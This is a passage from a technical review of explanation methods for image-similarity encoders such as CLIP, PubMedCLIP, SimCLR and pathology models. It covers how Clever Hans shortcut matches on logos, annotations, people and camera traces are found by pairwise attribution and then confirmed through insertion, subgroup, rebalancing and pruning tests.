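*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) extends FIxLIP to avoid this. A grammar parser groups each noun with its modifiers, and the method hides or shows each group as a whole. On 128 short radiology captions, grouping raised the area between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain next to standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41. On captions of more than 30 words, ungrouped tokens did slightly better on this measure, although the grouped formula fitted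 the scores better once the researchers adjusted for its smaller number of terms.

They also report that BiomedCLIP relies on marks people have added to images. In one scan, the caption's word "arrow" was strongly linked to a red arrow pointing at the spine, which is a correct match. A breast image is more worrying, because an arrow contributed more to the match with "nodule" than the nodule itself did. Such a model might miss nodules on a new scan, where no radiologist has yet drawn an arrow.

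Turning another scan upside down lowered the similarity from 0.4587 to 0.3061, and printed numbers became the main contributors. Rymarski and colleagues conclude that the model "frequently" favours such marks over the disease. Their examples are a reason to test for the problem, but they can't show how often it occurs. Erasing the arrows from a few hundred scans and recording the change in score would show that.

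Larger studies of medical grounding have so far used heatmaps. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmaps from seven models with regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. For pneumonia, the heatmap's strongest point was inside the marked region in 7.39% of cases for CLIP, 12.64% for BiomedCLIP and 83.66% for CARZero, a specialised X-ray model. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), the figure was only 5.56% even for CARZero.

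The low figures for CLIP and BiomedCLIP may partly come from how their maps were made. Neither model has attention between image and text, so the maps rely on the similarity of patch and text vectors. On COCO, such maps located objects far less often than integrated Jacobians did for the same CLIP model. Running a pairwise method on the same X-rays would show how much of the gap is due to the encoders. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) makes this more practical for FIxLIP, because with 1,000 to 100,000 model calls its method gives better explanations than the original regression.

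### Finding objects and understanding relations

Relations between objects are as hard to read from a caption-image matrix as word order is from a matrix for two sentences. If a photograph shows a cup on a book, the grounding can be perfect for both "a cup on a book" and "a book on a cup", so one has to compare the two captions' similarity scores to tell whether the model distinguishes them.

For each example, *Flow-CLIP* (2026) shows a map for each caption next to the difference between the captions' scores. For a picture of a man with a racket, CLIP gave the higher score to a caption that treated the racket as clothing. The maps show which patches supported each caption, but the score difference reveals the error. The same problem affects adjectives. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) examines which patches resemble "red" in "a yellow cylinder and a red cube". If a model scored each word separately against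 its best patches, swapping the two colours in the caption would leave the total score unchanged.

Subtracting one pair matrix from the other can help locate the source of a preference. For captions $b_1$ and $b_2$ with the same reference, the difference between their integrated Jacobians matrices adds up to

$$[f(a,b_1) - f(a,b_2)] - [f(r_a,b_1) - f(r_a,b_2)]$$

where $a$ is the photograph and $r_a$ is the black image. The expression in the right-hand brackets is the preference CLIP would have without seeing the photograph, perhaps because one wording is more common. If the cup captions score 0.31 and 0.30 with the photograph, and 0.16 and 0.15 with a black image, the whole preference comes from the wording.

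In everyday search, confusing objects may still matter more than confusing relations. *RePair* (2026) sorted CLIP's retrieval failures on COCO by type, allowing several types per failure. Wrong objects appeared in 44.0% of failures when CLIP searched for captions and 48.3% when it searched for images, while wrong relations appeared in 12.1% to 15.8%. But COCO rarely has two captions that differ only in who did what to whom, so retrieval on COCO would seldom reveal that a model ignores relations.

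## Finding Clever Hans matches in self-supervised and CLIP image encoders

Clever Hans matches occur among an encoder's correct scores, which people usually have no reason to check. An audit therefore has to examine correct scores as well as errors.

### The audit step by step

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to audit five image encoders. Their approach, with a few additions that make matches easier to count, has seven steps:

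1. Decide what the encoder is for, and list the parts of an image that shouldn't matter. For diagnosing X-rays, these include printed letters and arrows.
2. Choose pairs that the encoder rightly rates as similar, such as each image and its nearest neighbour from the same class. Do this before looking at any explanations.
3. Compute the pair matrix and compare its sum with the score.
4. Sum the matrix over patches and draw the strongest links.
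5. Measure how much of the score comes from the parts on the list.
6. Run the same pairs through other encoders, then try new pairs.
7. Write down a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

ResNet-50 usually outputs 2,048 numbers per image, so each pair takes 4,096 backward passes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 38,416 cells per pair.

For step 5, let $A$ and $A'$ be the patches that cover the suspect part in each image. Its share of the score is

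$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in A,\; i' \in A'} R_{ii'}}{\sum_{i,i'} R_{ii'}}$$

Suppose both photographs contain a logo, and the links between the two logos add up to 20 out of a score of 50, so $s = 0.4$. If the logo covers 3% of each photograph, spreading relevance evenly over all cells would give the logo pair a share of only $0.03 \times 0.03 = 0.0009$. For a person who fills half of each photograph, the even share would be 0.25, so an observed share of 0.3 would be unremarkable. Negative cells can push $s$ above 1, so it helps to report the positive and negative totals separately.

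An object detector can mark people automatically, which makes it practical to compute $s$ for hundreds of pairs. For whole groups of images, *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić et al., 2026) shifts the embeddings along concept directions and records how the similarity changes. The method can then retrieve other samples that are similar for the same reasons.

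A useful hypothesis for step 7 might be "CLIP gives two vehicle photographs a higher score if both carry this logo, whatever the vehicles, and SimCLR doesn't." This would be much easier to refute than "CLIP relies on artefacts" because it specifies a feature to edit and an encoder that should react differently.

### X-rays matched by their annotations

PubMedCLIP is CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues tested it in a setting that imitated the early pandemic, when COVID-19 X-rays were scarce. They combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection, 342 of them COVID-positive.

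PubMedCLIP rightly gave high scores to pairs of COVID-positive X-rays. But BiLRP linked text-like annotations in both images, whereas a doctor would look at the lungs. BiLRP found similar links in pairs from the other groups. The annotations differed in type and position between the two collections and were much more uniform in the NIH images.

That difference makes the annotations a shortcut. All the NIH images were negative, so an encoder that recognises an NIH annotation can identify most of the negatives without using the lungs. The GitHub negatives are harder to classify, and a classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings wrongly flagged 40% of them as COVID-19.

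The researchers also drew a t-SNE plot, which places images with similar embeddings close together on a plane. The images clustered more by source than by diagnosis. However, someone has to suspect that the source matters before colouring the points by it. BiLRP highlighted the annotations without requiring this suspicion, although a person still had to recognise them as irrelevant.

*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, describes the reliance on text as inherited from CLIP. This is plausible because PubMedCLIP was built from CLIP. Running the original CLIP on the same X-rays would show how much of the problem the radiology training added.

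### Trucks, fish and four encoders

To find out whether the problem went beyond X-rays, Kauffmann and colleagues compared CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a supervised ResNet-50 on photographs from ImageNet. The pairs they show come mainly from two classes, garbage trucks and coho, a kind of salmon that people often hold up for the camera. BiLRP gave these main matches:

| Encoder | Garbage trucks | Fish |
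|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo in the lower left corner | Face of the person holding the fish |
| SimCLR | Truck | Person's body |
| Barlow Twins | Truck | Person's body |
| Supervised | Truck, including wheels with roof | Mainly the fish |

The supervised encoder matched the objects better but did not separate their parts. A link between a wheel and a roof suggests that the encoder uses both only as evidence for "truck", which is enough to name the class but not to find a truck with similar wheels.

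A second analysis supports the finding about the logo. The researchers added the logo to every truck photograph and plotted each encoder's embeddings of the original and edited images together. Only CLIP's embeddings formed separate clusters for images with and without the logo.

The same kind of plot for fish is less clear-cut, because photographs with people lay close together for all four encoders, including the supervised one. The supervised encoder therefore also represents people, or something correlated with them, even though they contributed little to the matches that BiLRP showed.

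A few pairs from two classes can't establish how common these matches are. Earlier work had also reported that supervised classifiers relied on logos for garbage trucks, so that class was more likely than a random one to show a logo problem.

### When a person is the wrong match

The logo has nothing to do with whether a vehicle is a garbage truck. But a person holding a fish can be a relevant feature, because someone searching for holiday photographs may want images matched on the person. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that detecting people is useful for many tasks. The match is spurious only for someone who wants to compare the fish, so the audit starts by stating a purpose.

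Their stronger claim is that the three encoders trained without class labels are "unresponsive to fish features". Their own classification results suggest that this is too strong. Linear classifiers on the embeddings distinguished 16 fish classes with 82.2% accuracy for SimCLR and 83.1% for Barlow Twins. People and backgrounds may help with some classes but are unlikely to explain such high accuracy, so the embeddings probably contain a fair amount of information about the fish.

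A classifier can easily use a feature that contributes almost nothing to a dot product. Suppose an embedding has one entry for the person and one for the kind of fish. Two photographs of people with the same kind of fish both have the embedding (10, 1), and a photograph of a person with another kind has (10, −1). The first two have a dot product of 101 with each other, and each has a dot product of 99 with the third. The sign of the fish entry separates the two kinds of fish perfectly, but the entry contributes only 1 of the 101, so the pair matrix would show almost nothing but people.

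BiLRP therefore shows that people dominated the similarity score. This matters most for nearest-neighbour search, whereas a classifier can give the fish entry more weight. But a classifier may also learn to rely on the person if certain fish usually appear with people.

### Cropping, captions and feature suppression

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training objective, because cropping favours people near the centre of a photograph and caption matching favours text and faces.

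Random crops of a photograph often leave out a logo in its corner. As a simplified example, suppose every crop keeps half the width and half the height of the photograph, at a random position. Every crop then includes the centre, but only 1% include a point 5% of the way in from two adjacent edges, and both crops in a pair include that point only once in 10,000 times. Real crops vary in size, so the difference between centre and corner is smaller, but a corner logo would still rarely help to match two views.

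Cropping alone doesn't explain why the person wins over the fish, since both are often near the centre. Earlier experiments on feature suppression offer a reason. Feature suppression means that a network learns one useful feature and neglects others that would also have worked. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, trained networks on images that each contained two handwritten digits. One digit always measured 20 by 20 pixels, while the size of the other varied between training runs. They then tested how well a linear classifier could read the small digit from the embeddings. Its accuracy in per cent was:

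| Size of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, $\tau = 0.05$ | SimCLR, $\tau = 0.2$ | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

With the largest competing digit and $\tau = 0.2$, SimCLR's embeddings were barely better than an untrained network's for identifying the small digit. Supervised training was unaffected. SimCLR handled eight digits of equal size well, so having several objects wasn't the problem in itself. If the same happens in photographs, the presence of a person could make the embedding capture less about a much smaller fish.

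Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can minimise the contrastive loss while ignoring some features of the image. With very many negative examples, the loss has two parts. One rewards giving two views of the same image the same embedding, and the other rewards spreading different images evenly over a sphere. Suppose every image has a colour and a shape, which vary independently and are both evenly spread. An encoder that outputs only the colour can then achieve the same minimum loss as one that outputs only the shape.

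This only partly supports Kauffmann and colleagues' account. It shows that contrastive training can discard useful features, but also that something besides the loss must determine which ones. One candidate is how easily the network learns each feature. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Colour was already easy to read from an untrained network. Making the training task harder improved performance on shape and texture but worsened it on colour.

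Other studies support this. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that contrastive training has many local minima that discard significant information. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) found that SimCLR and MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, captured texture and colour well but shape poorly. It also found feature suppression in CLIP. Robinson and colleagues' proof doesn't cover Barlow Twins, which has a different loss. But Chen, Luo and Li saw suppression in preliminary tests of BYOL, which, like Barlow Twins, doesn't compare each image with negative examples.

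### Whether the data are to blame

Kauffmann and colleagues write that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models "arise less from the data and more from inductive biases", meaning the tendencies built into a model and its training. Misleading patterns in the data are the obvious alternative explanation, since garbage trucks would not match on a logo if their photographs didn't carry one. The abstract of the journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, drops the preprint's claim to be first but still calls inductive biases a primary source of the effects.

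Their best evidence comes from comparing SimCLR and Barlow Twins with the supervised encoder. All three use ResNet-50 and were trained on ImageNet photographs, so architecture and images can't easily explain why only the supervised encoder focused on the fish. But the supervised encoder was also explicitly trained, through its labels, to tell these kinds of fish apart.

The case is weaker for CLIP, because it learned from different images and its ResNet-50 ends in an attention layer instead of average pooling.

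*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) removes much of this difficulty by training CLIP and DINO, a self-supervised method that uses no captions, on the same data with the same architecture. The researchers then looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to group images by object or by the text in them, while DINO was more sensitive to colour schemes. This is good evidence that learning from captions makes an encoder more sensitive to printed text.

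Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) showed in *Invisible Shortcuts* that the data matter too. They kept the objective fixed and trained CLIP-style ResNet-50 encoders on three sets of 6.4 million web images that differed in how strongly caption topic was associated with camera details such as manufacturer and exposure (0.166, 0.255 or 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1). Camera traces interfered most with finding another photograph of the same object when this association was strongest, and tended to interfere least when it was weakest.

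The same study shows that training choices affect how much an encoder uses such patterns. Adding colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion when training a supervised ResNet-50 greatly reduced its sensitivity to both camera and processing traces, even though the training photographs were the same.

The data determine which irrelevant features coincide with the right answer, while the objective and the image alterations help determine which of those features the encoder picks up. The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming only the data or only the objective. One could test this explanation for the logo by training CLIP and SimCLR on the same photographs, once with logos and once without, and comparing the pair matrices.

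### Newer encoders

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined newer encoders through their nearest neighbours, internal features or classifiers. These methods can test whether the training objective explains Clever Hans matches, but they don't show which part of one image matched which part of another.

The preference for text appears again in SigLIP, which also learns from captions. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a feature in SigLIP that responds to the shape of a star, to the written word "star", and even to some of the word's letters. The features specific to DINOv2, which learns without captions, concerned depth, perspective and geometry. *RADIO1D* (2026) notes that DINOv3 underperforms at reading text. These results are consistent with the idea that captions make printed words useful, but they don't show that any of these encoders matches images for the wrong reasons.

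Camera traces give a more mixed picture. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 encoders. For six of them, they measured how many of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or other:

| Encoder | Training | Same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP | Captions | 59.0% |
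| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt | Class labels | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT | Class labels | 53.1% |

CLIP stands out, but SigLIP is less than one point above MoCo v3. Ramos and colleagues suspect that caption-trained encoders are more sensitive because their training alters the images very little. If they are right, the amount of alteration matters at least as much as the captions.

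A patch-level audit could easily miss this kind of match. Traces of a camera or of JPEG compression can spread over the whole image, so the links between them may look like ordinary matches between objects. For anomaly-detection models, Kauffmann and colleagues convert the image to frequencies and back before it enters the model. This leaves the output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies. The same conversion in front of an encoder would let BiLRP assign relevance to pairs of frequencies, which could reveal a match on fine noise.

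One result goes against the contrast between supervised and self-supervised encoders. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three vision transformers and found that DINO relied less on features outside the marked object than either the supervised model or the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches. The study concerns classification, so it doesn't directly contradict the fish matches, but it does make it too broad to conclude that self-supervised encoders match the background. *DINOv3* (2025) likewise reports the best robustness to image corruptions among the encoders it compared, although corruption tests don't measure reliance on logos or people.

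The most systematic evidence of Clever Hans matches comes from pathology. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so two slides can look alike because they come from the same hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten encoders. In all of them except Virchow2, the medical centre influenced a sample's 200 nearest neighbours more strongly than the cancer type did.

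A larger study by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found robustness problems in all 20 encoders it tested. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study, robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and encoders with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found that such fine-tuning made every encoder it tested more robust.

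*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* comes to the more favourable conclusion that two pathology encoders, UNI-v2 and TITAN, prioritize biological features over staining and scanner differences. But the best models in the study lost 6–10% accuracy on slides stained at several institutions, so an encoder that is sensitive to biological features can evidently still use some irrelevant ones.

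Repeating the original audit on DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 would require either an LRP method for transformers or integrated Jacobians. *HiLRP* (2026) provides LRP rules for vision transformers and explains the similarity between two views of one photograph, such as the original and its mirror image. Its heatmaps could quickly show whether an encoder recognises a photograph by the fish or the person, before anyone computes a full pair matrix.

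The choice of layer also matters for SigLIP 2. *RADIO1D* found three patch positions, the same in every image, that hold information about the whole picture. If the attribution stops at a late layer, a strong link between two of these positions may look like a match between small pieces of background. Tracing the attribution back to the pixels, or editing the image at those positions, would show whether anything there matched.

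## Confirming that a spurious match harms predictions

An encoder can match two X-rays by their printed annotations and still support an accurate classifier, because the classifier may give those annotations little weight. A pair matrix explains only the similarity score, so finding out whether a spurious match causes errors requires testing the classifier's predictions.

### From similarity to prediction

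Kauffmann and colleagues built their COVID-19 classifier by training a linear support vector machine (SVM) on PubMedCLIP's embeddings. Like the SVMs that Eberle and colleagues used to compare VGG-16's layers, it scores a new image by a weighted sum of similarities to the $N$ training images:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \langle \phi(x), \phi(x_i) \rangle + \theta$$

Here a positive score means COVID-19. Training sets the constant $\theta$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, which are positive or zero for COVID-positive images and negative or zero for the others. Each term contains a dot product of the kind that BiLRP explains, so a spurious match can affect the decision.

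Whether a spurious match changes the decision depends on which training images share the artifact. Suppose an SVM separates garbage trucks from other trucks using two training images of each, with a weight of 0.1 on each garbage truck, −0.1 on each other truck, and $\theta = 0$. A photograph of a fire engine has a similarity of 30 to each garbage truck and 34 to each other truck, so its score is $6.0 - 6.8 = -0.8$, and the SVM classifies it correctly. Adding a logo to the photograph raises its similarity to any training image with the same logo by 10. If only the garbage trucks carry the logo, the score becomes $8.0 - 6.8 = 1.2$, and the SVM classifies the fire engine as a garbage truck. If all four training images carry it, the score stays at −0.8. The weights in a standard SVM sum to zero, so a match that adds the same amount to every similarity cancels out.

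Other linear classifiers have the same form if their training includes an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the formula

$$\alpha_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda N}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \hat{y}_i}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the classifier's output for training image $i$, $\ell_i$ is its loss on that image and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses a similar decomposition to explain a network's predictions through its training examples. It also helps in choosing pairs to explain. For a misclassified image, one can rank the training images by $\alpha_i \langle \phi(x), \phi(x_i) \rangle$ and compute pair matrices for those at the top.

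### Comparing subgroups

The COVID-19 classifier had a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images. On the GitHub images alone it scored 75.2%, with a false-positive rate of 40%. It classified every NIH image correctly.

The classifier misclassified 10 of only 25 negative images, so the 40% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 61%. The gap between 88.6% and 75.2% depends on the same 25 images. All 70 positive test images came from GitHub, so the two figures differ only because the second leaves out 45 easy NIH negatives.

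The overall score also depends on the mix of sources. NIH supplied 94% of the negatives in the training set but only 64% in the test set. If the test set had matched the training mix, the same classifier would have scored about 94%, and its weakness on the GitHub images would have been even harder to notice.

A subgroup gap doesn't show what caused it. The GitHub images come from many places and may differ from the NIH images in positioning, image quality or the other diseases they show. Kauffmann and colleagues also applied LRP to the SVM itself. In COVID-positive images, the annotations were the strongest evidence for the disease. In negative images, annotations in the upper right corner counted as evidence against it. This supports their account, but it is another explanation of the model, not a test of what happens when an annotation changes.

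DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran such a test on networks they had trained on COVID-positive images from the same GitHub collection and negative images from the NIH. They swapped the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which, between a positive and a negative image. The predictions moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

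DeGrave and colleagues also found that moving the collarbone region to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Positioning can therefore act as a shortcut too, so erasing the annotations might not eliminate PubMedCLIP's false positives. Testing at another hospital can miss such a shortcut, because the same difference in positioning appeared in the team's second dataset, from Spain.

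### Adding the artifact to every image

To test the logo match, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on each encoder's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck. They then added a logo to all 400 test photographs. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Encoder | Original | Logo added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 |

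CLIP lost a net 18 correct answers, compared with two for the supervised encoder and one for SimCLR. With the logo added, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were "garbage truck", against under 15% for the other encoders. This concentration is stronger evidence of a spurious match than the number of lost answers, because the errors should have spread over more classes if the logo had merely damaged the pictures.

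The fall in accuracy probably understates the logo's influence. An image affects accuracy only if its predicted class changes, and the logo may help the classifier recognise real garbage trucks. Measuring how much the garbage-truck score rises for each image would be more sensitive.

The other encoders are a control for the edit. If the logo had covered a useful part of the trucks, their accuracy should have fallen as well. But they can't show whether CLIP reacted to the logo's text or would have reacted to any object in that corner. Testing that requires running CLIP on images with a different edit, such as a plain patch or scrambled letters of the same size in the same place.

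Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, show why the second control matters. They ranked the attention heads of two CLIP models by their response to text along the image border, and checked how well each ranking predicted the effect of switching off a head. They then repeated this with scrambled letters, a texture, a solid rectangle and a blank border. In the larger model, ViT-H/14, the rank correlation was 0.35 to 0.39 with real or scrambled letters and at most 0.175 without letters. In ViT-B/16, it was about 0.55 with a solid or blank border and 0.57 with real words. Some of the smaller model's apparent sensitivity to text was therefore a response to the border.

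Another test is to remove the artifact. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with a detector of manufacturing defects that relied partly on fine image noise. When they switched to a better resizing method, which removed the noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The equivalent test for trucks would be to paint out the logos on real garbage trucks and count how many the classifier then misses.

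### Breaking the correlation

People appear mostly with six of the 16 fish classes, so the presence of a person is a clue to the class. Kauffmann and colleagues made this clue useless by keeping only test images in which an object detector had found a person. They also reweighted the classes so that none counted for more than ten images. Their supplement gives accuracies for images without people as well:

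| Encoder | All images | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Every encoder did better on the full set than on either part. A plain average over the same images can't be higher than both parts, so the change in class weights must explain some of each drop. It is safer to compare the last two columns, where only Barlow Twins did worse on images with people than on those without, by 5.5 points. SimCLR's drop from 82.2% to 78.6% is weak evidence that people cause its errors, since it did equally badly without them.

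The types of error suggest more clearly that the spurious match harmed SimCLR's predictions. In the images with people, more than 70% of the errors by both SimCLR and Barlow Twins wrongly named one of the six classes that people usually appear with, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder. Small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on 110 images, a gain of 6.4 points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 15.5.

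Another approach is to vary the correlation in the training data. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained cancer classifiers on the embeddings of six pathology encoders, using slides from two hospitals. They varied the correlation between hospital and diagnosis over five settings, from none to the strongest possible. The number of training slides stayed the same, and the test slides never contained the correlation. Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose, which is good evidence that the classifiers had learned to use the hospital.

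This design also shows how much correlation an encoder can tolerate. An encoder whose embeddings group less by hospital doesn't always give a better classifier. KEEP grouped slides by hospital much less than KAIKO did, yet on one breast cancer dataset, with the simpler of two ways of combining patches, its accuracy averaged about 55% across the five settings, compared with 62% for KAIKO. Chance is 50%, so KEEP may have been bad at this task.

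*Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) describes a harsher version. In training, each hospital supplies only one class, and at test time the pairing is reversed. A classifier that recognises only the hospital would get every answer wrong, while one that had learned nothing would get about half right.

### Finding the artifact in the embeddings

For trucks, Kauffmann and colleagues' t-SNE plots matched the insertion test: only CLIP's embeddings clustered by logo. For fish, images with people were close together even in the embeddings of the supervised encoder, whose classifier did slightly better with people than without. A cluster therefore shows that the embeddings contain information about the artifact, but the classifier may not use it.

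Predicting the artifact from the embeddings is more objective than judging clusters by eye. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* predicts each image's hospital from its three nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. One can compare the accuracy of these predictions with chance, though this accuracy still doesn't show what a cancer classifier would use.

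### Removing the responsible features

If certain features inside the encoder cause the errors, removing them should make the errors disappear. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by removing feature maps, each the output of one filter, from an early layer of CLIP. They chose the maps that responded most strongly to text. The truck accuracies in per cent were:

| Maps removed | Original | Logo added |
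|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps restored accuracy on the photographs with logos to 85.0% without lowering it on the original photographs. This is causal evidence that the logo errors depended on the output of these maps. With 20 maps removed, the logo still made no difference, but accuracy fell by about four points on both sets, so equal accuracy on the two sets doesn't alone show that the repair was harmless.

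Kauffmann and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen maps. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison for attention heads in five CLIP models. They suppressed heads that they had identified as text-reading, then 20 random sets of the same size from the same late layers. The changes in accuracy on images with added text, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Selected heads | Random, average | Random, best of 20 |
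|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The selected heads did better than every random set, though only narrowly in the largest model. Comparing them with a single random set could have greatly overstated or understated their advantage. The random sets also lowered scores on ordinary images more, by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, compared with at most 3.3 for the selected heads.

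In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) gradually shifted the attention of CLIP's text-reading heads away from the image patches. The further they shifted it, the less the added text misled the model. In a CLIP-style model for diagnosing skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off the text-reading heads raised accuracy on such images by up to 19.3%.

Retraining the classifier after the removal makes the test stricter, because the new classifier may detect the artifact from other parts of the embedding. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) did this with an ordinary ImageNet network that was sensitive to Chinese watermarks. They ranked the entries of its embedding by how well each one separated photographs with and without the watermarks. Leaving out the top 0.5% considerably reduced the retrained classifier's dependence on watermarks,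 and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy.

Removal can also discard useful information. Carretero and colleagues tried using ComBat, a standard statistical correction, to remove differences between hospitals from the embeddings, but this lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 cases. Pruning CLIP would most obviously harm its ability to read text in images. Truck accuracy doesn't measure that ability, so one should also test the pruned encoder on a task that needs it, such as finding photographs of a particular street sign.

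### What each test requires

All of these tests require some knowledge of the artifact or the source of the images:

| Test | Knowledge required | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup accuracy | The group of each test image | Which difference between the groups caused the errors |
| Insertion | What the artifact looks like | How often it causes errors in ordinary images |
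| Rebalancing | Which images contain the artifact | Whether these images are harder for other reasons |
| t-SNE or predicting the artifact | Which images contain the artifact | Whether the classifier uses the information |
| Pruning | Examples with and without the artifact | What else the removed features did |

A pairwise audit needs neither group labels nor a classifier, but it can't provide an error rate.

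If a dataset records the source of each image, subgroup analysis can compare accuracy across sources in minutes, with no theory about what the encoder matched. It would have exposed the 40% false-positive rate without BiLRP. It can also catch faults that are hard to see in a patch-level matrix, such as camera traces spread over the whole image.

However, the labels often don't exist. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the limits of methods that rely on groups, along with small groups and several artifacts occurring at once. Five artifacts that can each be present or absent define 32 groups, so splitting the 400 truck photographs by group and class would leave fewer than two images per cell on average.

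When source labels are available, it makes sense to measure subgroup accuracy first, then compute pair matrices for the least accurate group, pairing its misclassified images with the training images that contributed most to the wrong answer. Without labels, the pair matrices have to come first. Either way, the insertion or removal test should use new images, because the images that suggested the artifact are likely to exaggerate its effect.
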